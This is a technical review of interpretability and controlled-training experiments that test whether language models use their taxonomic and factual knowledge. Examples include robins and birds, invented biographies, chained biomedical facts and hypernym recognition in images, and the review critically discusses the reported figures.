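| Type of name (person, place and so on) | 90.7 | 86.1 | 57.7 | 48.4 | 56.9 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.5 | 59.3 | 57.7 | 56.9 | 57.5 |
| End of a phrase | 83.2 | 58.5 | 57.7 | 56.2 | 57.3 |
| Grammatical role | 71.2 | 11.4 | 57.0 | 4.7 | 4.7 |

The probe for the start of a phrase was 26 points more accurate than guessing, yet erasing that property lowered BERT's accuracy by less than one point. The probe for names was only about 5 points more accurate than guessing, but erasing that property lowered BERT's accuracy by 9 points. A probe's accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how much a model uses a property.

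The errors were also consistent with losing part-of-speech information. After this information was erased, BERT's accuracy on determiners such as "the" fell from 82% to 17%, while its accuracy on nouns fell only from 43% to 34%. In some sentences BERT replaced "and" with "rotate" and "of" with "say". The result for grammatical role is uninformative because erasing it removed so many directions that removing the same number at random did just as much damage.

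A model may use a property even if erasing it has little effect, because linear probes can miss information stored in other forms. In a version of the experiment where BERT could see the word it had to predict, Elazar and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from one of the first seven layers. Probes on later layers could still recover it, with accuracy only 6 to 13 points below normal. A large effect can also be misleading, since erasing one property may remove others that tend to occur with it.

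### Damaging the link between two words

*Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models* (Davies, Jiang and Zhai, 2023) applied the idea to 14 relations between words, including hypernymy. In the hypernymy task, BERT or RoBERTa had to fill the blank in sentences such as "A laser is a ___ which creates coherent light", where the answer is "device".

For each relation, the researchers trained a small neural network, called a probe, to recognise whether the relation held between the blank and a candidate word. They then changed each number in the hidden state at the blank by at most 0.1, in the direction that moved the probe's answer towards no. Because the probe is not linear, this method can affect information that linear erasing would miss.

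They call a model competent at hypernymy if its predictions change when they damage hypernymy and stay the same when they damage any of the other 13 relations. The score for a task is

(share of predictions changed by the relevant damage + sum of the shares kept after each kind of irrelevant damage) / 14.

BERT scored an average of 0.381 over the 14 tasks, and RoBERTa 0.334. A model whose predictions changed completely every time would score 1/14, or 0.07, so Davies and colleagues conclude that both models are partly competent. They suggest that the models also rely on loose associations between words, which would explain why small changes in wording can disrupt their hypernym predictions.

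The score is hard to interpret because a model whose predictions never changed would get 13/14, or 0.93, without using hypernymy. But BERT's average of 0.381 implies that it kept only 33–41% of its predictions after irrelevant damage. BERT may depend on loose associations, but the nudges may also have damaged more than their target. Even random nudges did considerable harm when changes of up to 0.3 were allowed.

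### Category and similarity in four models

Rodriguez and colleagues studied property inheritance itself. They asked four instruction-trained models their questions about invented properties, such as the one about daxable robins. The models were Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and two sizes of Gemma 2, with 2 and 9 billion weights. For each category, the questions covered equal numbers of members and non-members. The non-members were split evenly between those most similar to the category and those least similar.

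The researchers measured similarity in two ways. One compares vectors computed from how words occur in text. The other, SPoSE, comes from experiments in which people saw three objects and picked the odd one out. On the SPoSE measure, bees are more similar to the average bird (0.92) than penguins are (0.82).

*Taxonomic sensitivity* is the share of questions on which a model favours "yes" for members and "no" for non-members. It was 0.84–0.90 on the questions built with the text measure and 0.79–0.85 on those built with SPoSE, where guessing would give 0.5 on either set. When the question changed the property, for instance from "are daxable" to "have feps", the models favoured "no" 83–98% of the time, so they were not just answering "yes" to related words.

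The probability of "Yes" also rose with similarity. The rank correlation was 0.26–0.42 for the text measure and 0.59–0.68 for SPoSE. These figures alone don't show that the models used similarity, because members are usually more similar to their category than non-members are. A model that used only the taxonomy would produce a positive correlation too. Comparing members with members and non-members with non-members is more informative, as in these answers from the larger Gemma model to the premise that garden tools are daxable:

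| Are these daxable? | Garden tool? | SPoSE similarity | Probability of "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shovels | Yes | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Hoses | Yes | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Spears | No | 0.81 | 0.55 |
| Ham | No | 0.13 | 0.01 |

The averages over all questions followed the same pattern. Greater similarity raised the probability of "Yes" for both members and non-members, but the average was mostly above 0.5 for members and rarely above it for non-members. Membership largely decided the answer, and similarity affected how certain it was, much as Sloman's participants favoured robins over penguins.

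The models were less sensitive to which category was the broader one. When the researchers reversed a question to ask whether birds are daxable given that robins are, the models switched from "yes" to "no" for only 24–49% of the related pairs. People also generalise from robins to birds, so "yes" is not always a mistake. But a model that responds only to whether the two words are related would give the same answer in both directions.

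### Swapping part of a hidden state

Rodriguez and colleagues applied *distributed alignment search* to find out whether the models worked out category membership and used the result. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced this method. It starts from a hypothesis about the steps of a computation, in this case that the model determines whether robins are a kind of bird, checks whether both sentences mention the same property, and answers "yes" if both conditions hold. The method then looks for a part of the hidden state that carries the result of the first step.

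Suppose one question asks about birds and robins, and another about an unrelated pair, tools and orchids. A swap works like this:

1. Run the model on the question about tools and orchids, and save the hidden state at "orchids" in a chosen layer.
2. Run it on the question about birds and robins, and stop at "robins" in the same layer.
3. Multiply both hidden states by a matrix *R*, which expresses them in new coordinates without losing information.
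4. Replace some of the new coordinates for "robins" with those for "orchids".
5. Convert the result back to the original coordinates and let the model finish. If the hypothesis is right, its "yes" should become "no".

In symbols, the edited hidden state is

*h*(new) = *R*⁻¹[(*I* − *D*)*R* *h*(robins) + *D* *R* *h*(orchids)].

*D* keeps the coordinates that the experimenter wants to swap and sets the rest to zero, and *I* − *D* does the reverse.

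The change of coordinates is necessary because one number in a hidden state can contribute to several pieces of information. For example, a hidden state might have only two numbers, whose sum shows whether the categories are related and whose difference shows something else. If the state is (3, 1) at "robins" and (−3, 1) at "orchids", the sums are 4 and −2, and the differences are 2 and −4. Replacing the first number would change both the sum and the difference. Swapping only the sum gives (0, −2), which has the sum from "orchids" and the difference from "robins".

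A computer gradually adjusts *R* so that the answers after a swap match the hypothesis as often as possible, while the model's weights stay fixed. Rodriguez and colleagues used 3,000 questions to adjust *R* and about 1,000 others for testing. Their version of the method, from *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), also learns how many coordinates to swap.

*Interchange intervention accuracy* measures the result:

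(swaps after which the model gives the predicted answer) / (all swaps).

The predicted answer is always the right answer to the question that supplied the new coordinates. If both questions have the same right answer, the swap should not change the answer, so a swap with no effect would score about 0.5.

### When similarity and taxonomy conflict

At the best location in each model, the swaps scored 0.86–0.90 with the text measure and 0.80–0.85 with SPoSE. These scores are about as high as the models' taxonomic sensitivity, so the swaps controlled the answers about as reliably as the models had answered before the swaps.

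Swaps worked well at the last token of the second noun, around layer 10 in Mistral and layers 10–20 in the larger Gemma. They worked poorly at the first noun, as expected, because a model that processes text from left to right cannot relate birds to robins before it reaches "robins". Swaps at the end of the question also worked, but by then the model may have already computed its answer, so the swap may transfer only the answer "no".

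A search that adjusts so many numbers might produce an effect that has little to do with the task. As a control, the researchers trained swaps to make the model favour the arbitrary words "chart" and "view" in place of "Yes" and "No". These swaps always scored lower than the real ones, so the flexibility of the search does not fully explain the real scores.

The most revealing test used atypical members and very similar non-members, pairs for which similarity suggests the wrong answer. The researchers trained the swaps on all kinds of pairs, then tested them on these conflicting ones.

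| Model | Text measure, all pairs | Text measure, conflicting pairs | SPoSE, all pairs | SPoSE, conflicting pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.67 |

The scores on conflicting pairs are above 0.5. They should be well below 0.5 if the swapped coordinates carried only SPoSE similarity, so the coordinates also carry something closer to category membership. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude from the drop that the models mix taxonomy and similarity in the same part of the hidden state.

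Missing knowledge could also explain part of the drop, since a model is probably least likely to know the category of atypical members. For example, one pair in the study is sea animal and coral. A model that classifies coral as a plant would get this pair wrong even if it reasoned purely from its taxonomy. Asking each model directly whether coral is a sea animal would help separate the two explanations.

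These results support the claim that information related to category membership affects the models' answers, and that the similarity measures in the study do not fully account for this effect. The results do not show that the models look up robins in a hierarchy and apply a rule equally to every bird.

Even when every swap works, it can be unclear what information the swapped part stores. Geiger and colleagues trained a language model to judge whether one sentence follows from another when they differ in a single word, such as "dog" and "mammal". Their swaps worked every time, which suggested that the swapped part stored the relation between the two words. Further analysis showed that it stored the identity of each word separately. The swap at "robins" may likewise bring in "tools" and "orchids", and later layers may then work out that they are unrelated. The model would still be using its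 taxonomic knowledge, but at a later stage than the hypothesis suggests.

These experiments also use a task at which the models mostly succeed. To find unused knowledge, a researcher would have to repeat the swaps in a task format where the same model fails.

### Making a model follow a probe

Park, Pyun and Jo (2025), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, tried to repair such a failure while the model was computing its answer. They trained two linear probes on the same hidden states: a knowledge probe, which predicts the right option, and a prediction probe, which predicts the option the model will choose.

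Suppose the prediction probe scores options A and B at 2 and 1, so the model is about to choose A, while the knowledge probe scores them at 0.5 and 1.5. The method, called KAPPA, makes the smallest change to the hidden state that gives the prediction probe the scores 0.5 and 1.5 as well. The model should then choose B. If *W* contains the prediction probe's weights, *k* the knowledge scores and *p* the prediction scores, the edited state is

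*h*(new) = *h* + *W*(*W*ᵀ*W*)⁻¹(*k* − *p*).

The researchers multiplied *k* by 30 when they edited one layer and by 10 when they edited several. The table shows accuracy in percent after edits to six layers.

| Model | Benchmark | Before | After | Knowledge probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 56.7 | 73.5 | 76.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | BBQ-Age (bias about age) | 59.9 | 76.8 | 89.1 |
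| Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K (school mathematics) | 32.6 | 36.6 | 36.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU STEM (science and mathematics exams) | 54.7 | 54.2 | 54.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | TruthfulQA | 58.8 | 64.1 | 80.1 |

The edits show that the directions read by the prediction probe affect the model's choice. It is less certain that the model already had the knowledge, because the knowledge probe learned from correct answers to other questions in the same benchmark. Any source of good answers could raise accuracy when connected to the output in this way. As with other probes, a fair control would supply *k* from a classifier that uses only the text of the questions.

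On about half of the bias questions, for example, the right answer is that the text doesn't give enough information. Llama chose that option only 13–27% of the time, and the knowledge probes chose it 38–51%. The probes may simply have learned to choose it more often, which is similar to moving a threshold.

The gap was also smallest on the tests that depend most on stored facts. The knowledge probes beat the models by at most 0.2 points on MMLU STEM and ARC-Challenge, another science test. Edits trained on one benchmark usually helped little on another, although some transferred between similar tasks. These results suggest that the probes found patterns specific to each benchmark more often than a general signal of what the model knows.

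On school mathematics, Qwen got 47.8% right when it had to choose an option at once, and the best edit raised this to only 49.6%. It got 91.6% right when it wrote its answers freely without options. Park and colleagues graded the two formats differently, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the obstacle here was different, and that Qwen mainly needed to work out the answer before giving it.

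### Editing a taxonomy with labelled slots

In *TaxoSAE*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 small on all the animal facts and category links in their experiment, then attached a *sparse autoencoder* to it. This network rewrites a hidden state as a long list of features, few of them active at once, and then reconstructs the hidden state from the list. They reserved a labelled slot in the list for each category in a small taxonomy, with 18 animals at the lowest level and six classes, such as mammals and birds, above them.

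One kind of edit switched off the labelled slot for "cow" and switched on the one for "eagle". Asked "What covers a cow's body?", the model should then answer "feathers". Swaps between animals worked 43.6% of the time, and swaps between classes 27.6%. Swaps using features chosen from ordinary sparse autoencoders worked almost as often, at 40.5% and 25.5%. On a second taxonomy, made of facts about invented people, swaps using the labelled slots worked 84.7% of the time at the lowest level and 41.8% at the next.

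Turning a slot down gave clearer results. The researchers weakened each slot until the model correctly answered at most 5% of questions about that slot's category. It still answered 91–100% of the other questions correctly. When they did the same with ordinary features for whole classes of animals, accuracy on the other questions fell to 43%. The labelled slots therefore let them suppress, for example, facts about mammals with little effect on facts about birds.

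These edits do not show property inheritance. GPT-2 had learned the facts about each animal directly, so it could output what covers a cow without having learned that a cow is a mammal. The links between slots also come from the added network, because the researchers trained it to activate "mammal" whenever "cow" was active. The edits show that this network can locate and change some of the information GPT-2 uses, but the failed swaps show that this control is incomplete.

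### Unnatural states and unused routes

Editing a hidden state can produce one that the model would never reach by itself. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove this for a simple case. Suppose all natural states lie within a circle of radius 1, with the points (1, 0) and (0, 1) on its edge. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from its centre. The researchers also found that interventions produce unnatural states in practice, including interventions that use sparse autoencoders or the version of distributed alignment search that Rodriguez and colleagues used.

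An unnatural state is harmless if it differs from natural ones only in ways that don't affect later layers. But it can mislead the experimenter if it activates a route the model does not normally use. For example, a group of units might respond only to a combination of numbers that no ordinary sentence produces. A swap could create this combination, and the units could then change "yes" to "no". The experimenter would count this as a success, although the model never uses those units to judge whether a robin is a bird. Grant and colleagues built artificial networks in which this happens.

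Distributed alignment search is prone to this error because it searches for any change that produces the predicted answer. The control with "chart" and "view" does not rule the error out, since an unused route might lead to "yes" and "no" but not to those words. KAPPA may be more prone to it, because multiplying the knowledge scores by 10 or 30 pushes the prediction scores far beyond the knowledge probe's original values.

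Researchers can reduce the risk by measuring how far the edited states lie from ordinary ones and penalising that distance while they search for *R*. When Grant and colleagues did this in a language model with 7 billion weights, the edited states became more like ordinary ones, and the swaps produced the predicted answers as often as before.

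## Training experiments that control what a model has learned

Nobody outside a company can check all the text its language model was trained on. When such a model fails to state that robins have air sacs, a researcher has to infer from its answers to other questions whether it ever learned the facts it needed. Researchers can avoid this problem by inventing people, animals or properties, training a model on text about them, and asking questions whose answers follow from that text but don't appear in it. They can also leave out a fact to test whether the model can answer without it.

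Controlling the training text doesn't guarantee that the model learned it, so these experiments still need to test recall. But if a model recalls an invented fact, the fact must have come from that text.

### A hundred thousand invented people

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 fictional people. Each biography gave a birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and city of work. Anya Briar Forger, for example, was born on October 2, 1996, and studied Communications. They then trained the models to answer questions about half of the people and tested them on the other half. The training data included biographies of everyone in the test but no questions about them.

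In a companion paper, Allen-Zhu and Li had found that a model's ability to answer even simple questions, such as which city Anya was born in, depended on how the biographies were written. Models that read one biography per person answered 9.7% correctly. Models that read the same facts in five differently worded biographies per person, with the sentences in random order, answered more than 96% correctly. Varied wording seems to tie the facts more closely to the person's name.

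The harder questions tested models that recalled birth dates almost perfectly and fields of study 98% of the time. One question was whether a person was born in an even month. Others used an arbitrary "luckiness" score from 0 to 99 for each of 100 fields of study. The models had to learn these scores from the training questions. The table shows accuracy in percent after training on 50,000 people.

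| Question | Guessing | Answering at once | Writing the fact first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was this person born in an even month? | 50.0 | 95.3 | 99.5 |
| Was this person born in a later month than another? | 54.2 | 85.6 | 99.0 |
| What is the remainder when the field's score is divided by 5? | 20.0 | 31.6 | 99.3 |
| Is this person's field luckier than another's? | 50.5 | 53.9 | 99.6 |
| By how much? | 1.0 | 1.1 | 98.4 |

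For the last column, half of the training examples stated the relevant fact before the answer, and the models did the same in the test. For example, a model would write "Communications" and then the remainder. The question didn't include that word, so the model had to retrieve it. This is good evidence of unused knowledge, because stating the fact first helped the model without giving it the missing fact. When the same models had to answer immediately, they did little better than models trained without such examples.

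Accuracy also depended on retrieval. After training on 10,000 people, a model wrote the right birth month 91.0% of the time and scored 94.2% at judging whether the month was even. That is close to the 95.5% (0.910 + 0.090 × 0.5) it would have scored if it had always judged correctly after writing the right month and guessed otherwise.

When the question asked for the luckiness score itself, a model got 91.7% right even without writing the field first. Each field has its own score, so learning the score is like learning a second name for the field, whereas dividing the score by 5 gives 20 unrelated fields the same answer.

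Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that these weaknesses are inherent to language models. They also write that models barely beat guessing when ranking 100 fields, even with 2.5 million training examples. One of their own experiments contradicts this. With 5 million people and a larger model, accuracy at judging which of two fields was luckier rose from 51.4% after training on 50,000 people to 69.7% after training on 2.5 million. Only accuracy on the exact difference between two scores stayed close to guessing, at 1.2%. The models could learn most of these tasks, but inefficiently.

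The models did even worse on reversed questions, which listed all the other facts about a person and asked for the first name. Every biography began with the person's name, and the models almost never answered these questions correctly, even after training on the same kind of question about other people. Accuracy improved when the researchers rewrote the biographies so that some facts came before the name. The experiment shows the reversal curse in a setting where the order of the training text is known.

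### What later work found

Allen-Zhu and Li also tested GPT-4 in 2023. It could give the next sentence of *Pride and Prejudice* 65.9% of the time, but the preceding sentence only 0.8% of the time. *Physics of language models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2025), the conference version of the paper, extends the conclusions to GPT-4o. These models are now old, and many newer ones write out their reasoning by default, the method that solved the classification and comparison tasks.

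Writing out intermediate steps can sometimes help with reversed questions too. GPT-4 could often find the Bible verse before a given one by writing down the verse's number, subtracting one and recalling the verse with that number. The experiments are therefore better evidence of what small models can do in a single step than of the limits of current models.

Later experiments also found that a model can sometimes reverse a fact it has read in only one direction. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of giving Gemini 1.5 Flash new information, putting documents in the prompt and fine-tuning the model on them. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a small set of text.

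In one test, the model was given a description of a fictional celebrity and had to pick the name from four options. With the documents about the celebrities in its prompt, it was nearly always right. After fine-tuning on text that put these celebrities' names only before their descriptions, it scored near zero, below the 25% expected from guessing. It wrongly preferred the names of other celebrities in the text, which sometimes came after the description.

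But when the researchers fine-tuned the model on a large set of connected facts about invented categories, it reversed some of them with above-chance accuracy. They suggest that the model could also infer the answer from related facts. A model trained on "birds include eagles" may be more likely to conclude that eagles are birds if it was also trained on "eagles have wings." The near-zero scores may therefore apply mainly to isolated facts.

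*Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025) proposes a general explanation. Rats exploring a maze when they are neither hungry nor thirsty ignore the food and water, but go straight to them when they need them later. The researchers argue that language models mostly lack this ability, because training stores information in a form suited to the task at hand. In their experiments, models did better on many tests of this ability when a lookup system put the relevant training text back in the prompt. That system always found the right text, so the result doesn't show how well a realistic search would work.

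### Memorised facts in two-step questions

In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) studied off-the-shelf models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They took facts from biomedical and academic databases. Before fine-tuning, the models correctly answered at most 6% of questions about these facts.

The researchers fine-tuned the models on single facts, such as these:

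- "Which gene or protein is expressed in embryo?" (IGFBP3)
- "Which drug targets the gene or protein IGFBP3?" (Mecasermin)

They then asked a *chaining* question: which drug targets the genes or proteins expressed in the embryo? To answer it, the model has to link "embryo" to IGFBP3 and IGFBP3 to Mecasermin. This resembles linking a robin to birds and birds to air sacs.

After 50 passes through 1,000 facts, the six models recalled 97–99.8% of them but answered only 5–18% of the chaining questions. Dai and colleagues call this the *Knowing–Using Gap*. The gap did not close in larger models or when the researchers added more facts.

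The models did much better, at 77–98%, on questions that asked what two facts had in common, such as which protein carries two named drugs. These questions are easier because either fact alone gives the answer, so a model that links one of the drugs to the protein can answer without comparing the two.

In separate experiments, the researchers taught a model only the facts needed for one question and tested it after every training pass. Models that learned to answer the chaining question reliably did so an average of two to six passes after memorising the facts. After 30 passes, the models answered 30–61% of the chaining questions.

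The recall scores may overstate what the models had learned, because the recall test used the same questions as the training. A model could memorise the reply to one exact question without linking the fact to "embryo" in a way that helps it answer other questions. Allen-Zhu and Li's models had a similar problem when trained on only one biography per person. Testing recall with reworded questions would show how much of the gap arises before the models have to combine facts.

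### Moving a hidden state to another layer

Dai and colleagues tested whether a model that failed a chaining question already had useful information in its hidden states. Their method, *self-patching*, works like this:

1. Run the model on the chaining question and save the hidden state at "embryo" in one layer, such as layer 27.
2. Run the model on the same question again, but stop at another layer, such as layer 18.
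3. Replace the hidden state at "embryo" with the saved one, and let the model finish.
4. Repeat this for every pair of layers. Count the question as recovered if any pair produces the right answer.

All the information comes from the model's own processing of the question. The table compares self-patching with two alternatives on the biomedical chaining questions. In one, the researchers asked the model to write out two reasoning steps. In the other, they copied in a hidden state from an unrelated question. All figures are percentages.

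| Model | No help | Written reasoning | State from an unrelated question | Self-patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 7.8 | 13.2 | 15.0 | 44.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 11.4 | 28.8 | 18.4 | 54.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.4 | 39.0 | 19.4 | 50.4 |

Across all six models and both databases, self-patching multiplied chaining accuracy by 2.2 to 6.2. These figures are an upper limit, because the researchers had to know the right answer to tell which pair of layers worked.

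The comparison with unrelated states is also uneven. Qwen2.5 3B has 36 layers, so self-patching gave it 1,296 chances to answer each question. The unrelated states had only 36 chances, because the researchers copied each one only into the layer it came from. A model is unlikely to name a particular drug by accident, but this one had just memorised a limited set of answers, so some of its 1,296 attempts could be right by chance. A fairer control would try the unrelated states in all 1,296 layer combinations.

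The written-reasoning scores may be too low, because the researchers marked an answer wrong if the model left out the label "Answer:". Asking for written reasoning lowered Qwen2.5 3B's score from 79.8% to 38.7% on the easier questions about what two facts had in common, and missing labels could explain part of that drop.

Better evidence is that the useful states came from early or late layers and helped only when copied into middle layers. The results were similar when the researchers saved the state from the single-fact question about embryo instead of the chaining question, with a correlation of 0.80 across pairs of layers. Dai and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning stores new facts where they support direct recall but don't reach the middle layers, which combine facts.

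Self-patching may also help by giving the model more computation. A state moved from layer 27 back to layer 18 goes through layers 19 to 27 a second time. The model may need this second pass to look up the drug after finding the gene, much as Huginn-0125 needed more rounds to work out that the glow sticks were too big. If so, the model had both facts but failed because it had too few layers, not because of where it stored the facts. Extra computation can't explain why moving early states forward also worked, since these states skip layers.

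### A training method based on the diagnosis

Dai and colleagues then tried to make models use new facts better without any intervention at test time. Their method, *layer-wise representation self-distillation*, changes the fine-tuning. It pulls the hidden state in a middle layer, halfway through the model, towards the state in a later layer, three-quarters of the way through. For each token in a name such as "embryo", the method adds a penalty:

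‖*h*(middle) − *h*(late)‖² / ‖*h*(late)‖².

The penalty is zero when the two states are identical. The method treats the late state as fixed, so the penalty changes only the layers up to the middle one. The researchers average the penalty over the tokens in the name, multiply it by a number λ and add it to the usual training error. The model still trains only on single facts.

The table shows chaining accuracy in percent with ordinary fine-tuning and with λ set to 1.

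| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 8.5 | 16.6 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 9.6 | 18.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8.9 | 10.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13.2 | 15.7 |

Accuracy improved in all 12 comparisons (three training runs for each of the four models). The facts were the same and recall stayed at about 98% or higher, so the gain probably came from better use of the facts. But the models still got more than four in five chaining questions wrong, so the method closed only a small part of the gap.

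The experiment doesn't settle why the method works. The same penalty had no effect when the researchers applied it to the words just before the name, so the position matters. But in Qwen2.5 3B, pulling layer 11 towards layer 18 raised accuracy to 15.3%, and the reverse raised it to 15.9%. If both directions help, moving facts from late layers to middle ones can't be the whole explanation.

### An invented taxonomy in ordinary training text

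Models learn most of their facts from ordinary text, before any fine-tuning. In *Latent Taxonomies*, Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) introduced invented facts at this stage. They continued training partly trained models, with 70 million to 7 billion weights, on the original text mixed with sentences such as "hodger gruffres branely".

The sentences described eight invented entities in a small taxonomy of two groups, each containing two pairs. No sentence named a group or said which entities belonged together. The only clue was how many properties two entities shared: six if they were in the same pair, four if they were in different pairs of the same group, and two if they were in different groups.

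One entity, which could be called the robin of this taxonomy, also had a property that the text never stated for its partner, the sparrow. Each of the six entities outside that pair had a property of its own. The researchers then tested which of these seven properties the model would extend to the sparrow. They measured the *induction advantage*:

log p(robin's property) − average log p(the six other properties).

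All the probabilities are for text about the sparrow. The result is an average over 12 sentence patterns, ten of which were not in the training text. If the first term is −2.5 and the second is −3.9, the advantage is 1.4, which means the robin's property is about four times as probable as a typical property of the others.

As training progressed, models came to favour attributing the robin's property to the sparrow. This preference disappeared when the researchers removed the shared properties from the training text, which is strong evidence that those properties caused it. Nobody could run the same test with real robins and sparrows, because ordinary training text mentions their shared properties in so many places.

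The taxonomy was also present in the hidden states. The researchers clustered the eight entities by similarity, first into four pairs and then into two groups of two pairs. The clusters did not match the taxonomy before the models read the invented sentences. Afterwards, they matched it exactly in OLMo 2 1B and almost exactly in Pythia 160M. The method always produces a tree of this shape, but there are 315 ways to arrange eight entities in it, so an exact match is unlikely to be luck.

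Larger models generally had a smaller induction advantage when trained on the same amount of invented text, although they memorised the facts faster. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that a large model can store every fact separately, while a small one benefits more from grouping similar entities. Size may not be the only cause, since each model kept the learning rate (the size of its training steps) from its original training. Larger models might also form these groups with more data.

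A small advantage may also reflect accurate learning rather than a failure to use knowledge. The training text stated the property thousands of times for the robin and never for the sparrow, so a model that predicts this text well should learn that only the robin has it. Larger models may have learned the text more precisely, just as someone who knows birds well would not assume that a sparrow has a robin's red breast.

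Another experiment comes closer to testing whether models use what they have learned. The researchers trained models only on the shared properties and introduced the robin's extra property in the prompt. After a few repetitions, the models extended it to the sparrow more than they extended the other entities' properties, so they were applying a grouping learned in training to new information. When the prompt grouped the entities differently, the models came to follow the prompt's grouping.

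### Inheritance from a category

All of these tests measure how a property spreads between siblings, such as from robins to sparrows. They do not test property inheritance, because the models are never given a statement that a category has a property. The models could succeed through similarity alone, because entities in the same group always share more properties with each other than with entities in other groups. The taxonomy has no members like penguins or bats, which differ from most of their category.

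Lampinen and colleagues did test inheritance in their comparison of fine-tuning with prompts. They took 110 real categories of animals and objects, with their properties, and replaced the words with invented ones. The documents might state that gruds are abmes and that abmes are rony, and the model had to infer that gruds are rony. The wrong options used properties that belonged to other things in the documents, so the model couldn't succeed just by picking a familiar word.

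Gemini 1.5 Flash did better on these inferences with the documents in the prompt than after fine-tuning on them. Putting the documents in the prompt helped little in the hardest cases, where the only fact they stated about a category was which broader category it belonged to. But for the largest sets of documents, the researchers included only a random eighth in the prompt, so that fact may sometimes have been missing.

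Lampinen and colleagues also had a model write inferences from the documents, which they added to the fine-tuning text. This improved the fine-tuned model's performance, often beyond what it achieved with the documents in its prompt. The method is a practical remedy, but it makes the test less informative about inference, because the added text may include the conclusion being tested, which the model could then recall without inferring it.

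### Recognising birds without being taught the word

In *Cross-Modal Taxonomic Generalization in (Vision-) Language Models*, Xu, Sandoval-Castañeda and colleagues (2026) withheld facts instead of adding them. They asked whether a model that has learned from text that crows are birds can use this knowledge to recognise a bird in a photograph.

They connected a ready-made language model to an image encoder that had been trained on pictures without text or labels. They placed a small network, the *projector*, between the two to convert the encoder's output into vectors that the language model can process. They trained only the projector and kept the weights of the language model and the encoder fixed. The training questions were about specific categories, such as "Is there a crow in this image?" In the strictest version, no question contained any of the 53 hypernyms in the study. They then tested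 the combined model on new photographs, using questions about hypernyms such as "bird".

The results are *macro F1* scores. F1 is the harmonic mean of the proportion of the model's "yes" answers that are right and the proportion of questions calling for "yes" that it answers "yes". Macro F1 averages this score with the corresponding score for "no", so a model can't do well by always giving the more common answer. For example, the test had 332 questions about mammals that called for "yes" and 149 that called for "no". A model that always said "yes" would be right 69% of the time, but its macro F1 would be only 41 out of 100.

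With Qwen3-8B as the language model, the system scored 78.4 on hypernyms it had never seen paired with a picture. Always giving the more common answer would score 39.2, and answering at random would score about 50. Smaller Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 models also recognised hypernyms better than chance. When the researchers replaced a language model's learned weights with random ones, the system still learned the specific categories but scored close to chance on the hypernyms. The system's knowledge of hypernyms must therefore have come from the language model's training on text.

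### Mismatched pictures

Xu and colleagues then tested whether the model was simply applying the rule that a crow is a bird. They trained new projectors with the wrong photographs for each word, in two ways:

- In the *across-category shuffle*, the word "crow" might go with pictures of kayaks and "cardinal" with pictures of hummus.
- In the *within-category shuffle*, "crow" might go with penguins and "cardinal" with eagles, so that the pictures for different birds still showed birds.

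If the model applied the rule to anything it had learned to call a crow, it would answer "yes" to "bird" in both cases. Qwen3-8B scored 79.8 after the within-category shuffle but 50.0 after the across-category shuffle, which is no better than chance.

To measure the difference, the researchers calculated *visual coherence*, the average similarity between the image encoder's vectors for pictures in the same category. It averaged 0.27 for the original pictures and 0.12 after the across-category shuffle. With the original pictures, the smaller models recognised a hypernym better when the pictures in its category were more alike (p < 0.01).

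The language models' knowledge of hypernyms, measured with text-only questions such as whether a crow is a type of bird, did not predict which hypernyms they would recognise in pictures (p = 0.96). Two Qwen3 models scored 78.5 and 88.5 on these questions, while always giving the more common answer would score 46.7. The knowledge may still be necessary, since models with random weights failed. But the result suggests that once a model has the knowledge, whether the model can use it depends more on the pictures.

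The model may have known that crows are birds but failed to use this knowledge when the pictures did not fit together. Alternatively, the projector may never have given the language model anything it represented as a crow. To pass its training questions, the projector only had to make the model say "yes" to "crow" when shown a kayak. Its vectors might have done this without activating anything else the model knew about crows. Asking whether the thing in the picture has feathers would help distinguish these explanations.

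Xu and colleagues also exchanged whole categories, for example by pairing words for birds with pictures of school supplies. Each category's pictures were still visually coherent, but they were the wrong ones. The score was 51.5, compared with 57.5 for the correct pictures, and the difference was not statistically significant. Random answers would again score about 50, so this experiment provides little evidence that coherent but wrong pictures are enough. The researchers describe both scores as above chance because they compare them with 34.7, the score for always giving the more common answer.

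### Control and realism

The main drawback of controlling what a model learns is that the training becomes less realistic. Sobotka and colleagues had to put invented sentences in every batch of training text for 5,000 steps, because when they added them less often, the models did not even memorise the stated facts. In real text, a fact about a rare bird recurs much less regularly. When the researchers repeated the experiment with larger batches, in which the invented sentences made up only about 0.1% of the text, the models still favoured the robin's property for the sparrow but learned to do so more slowly. In the main experiment, both the facts and the grouping faded within a few hundred steps once the invented sentences stopped.

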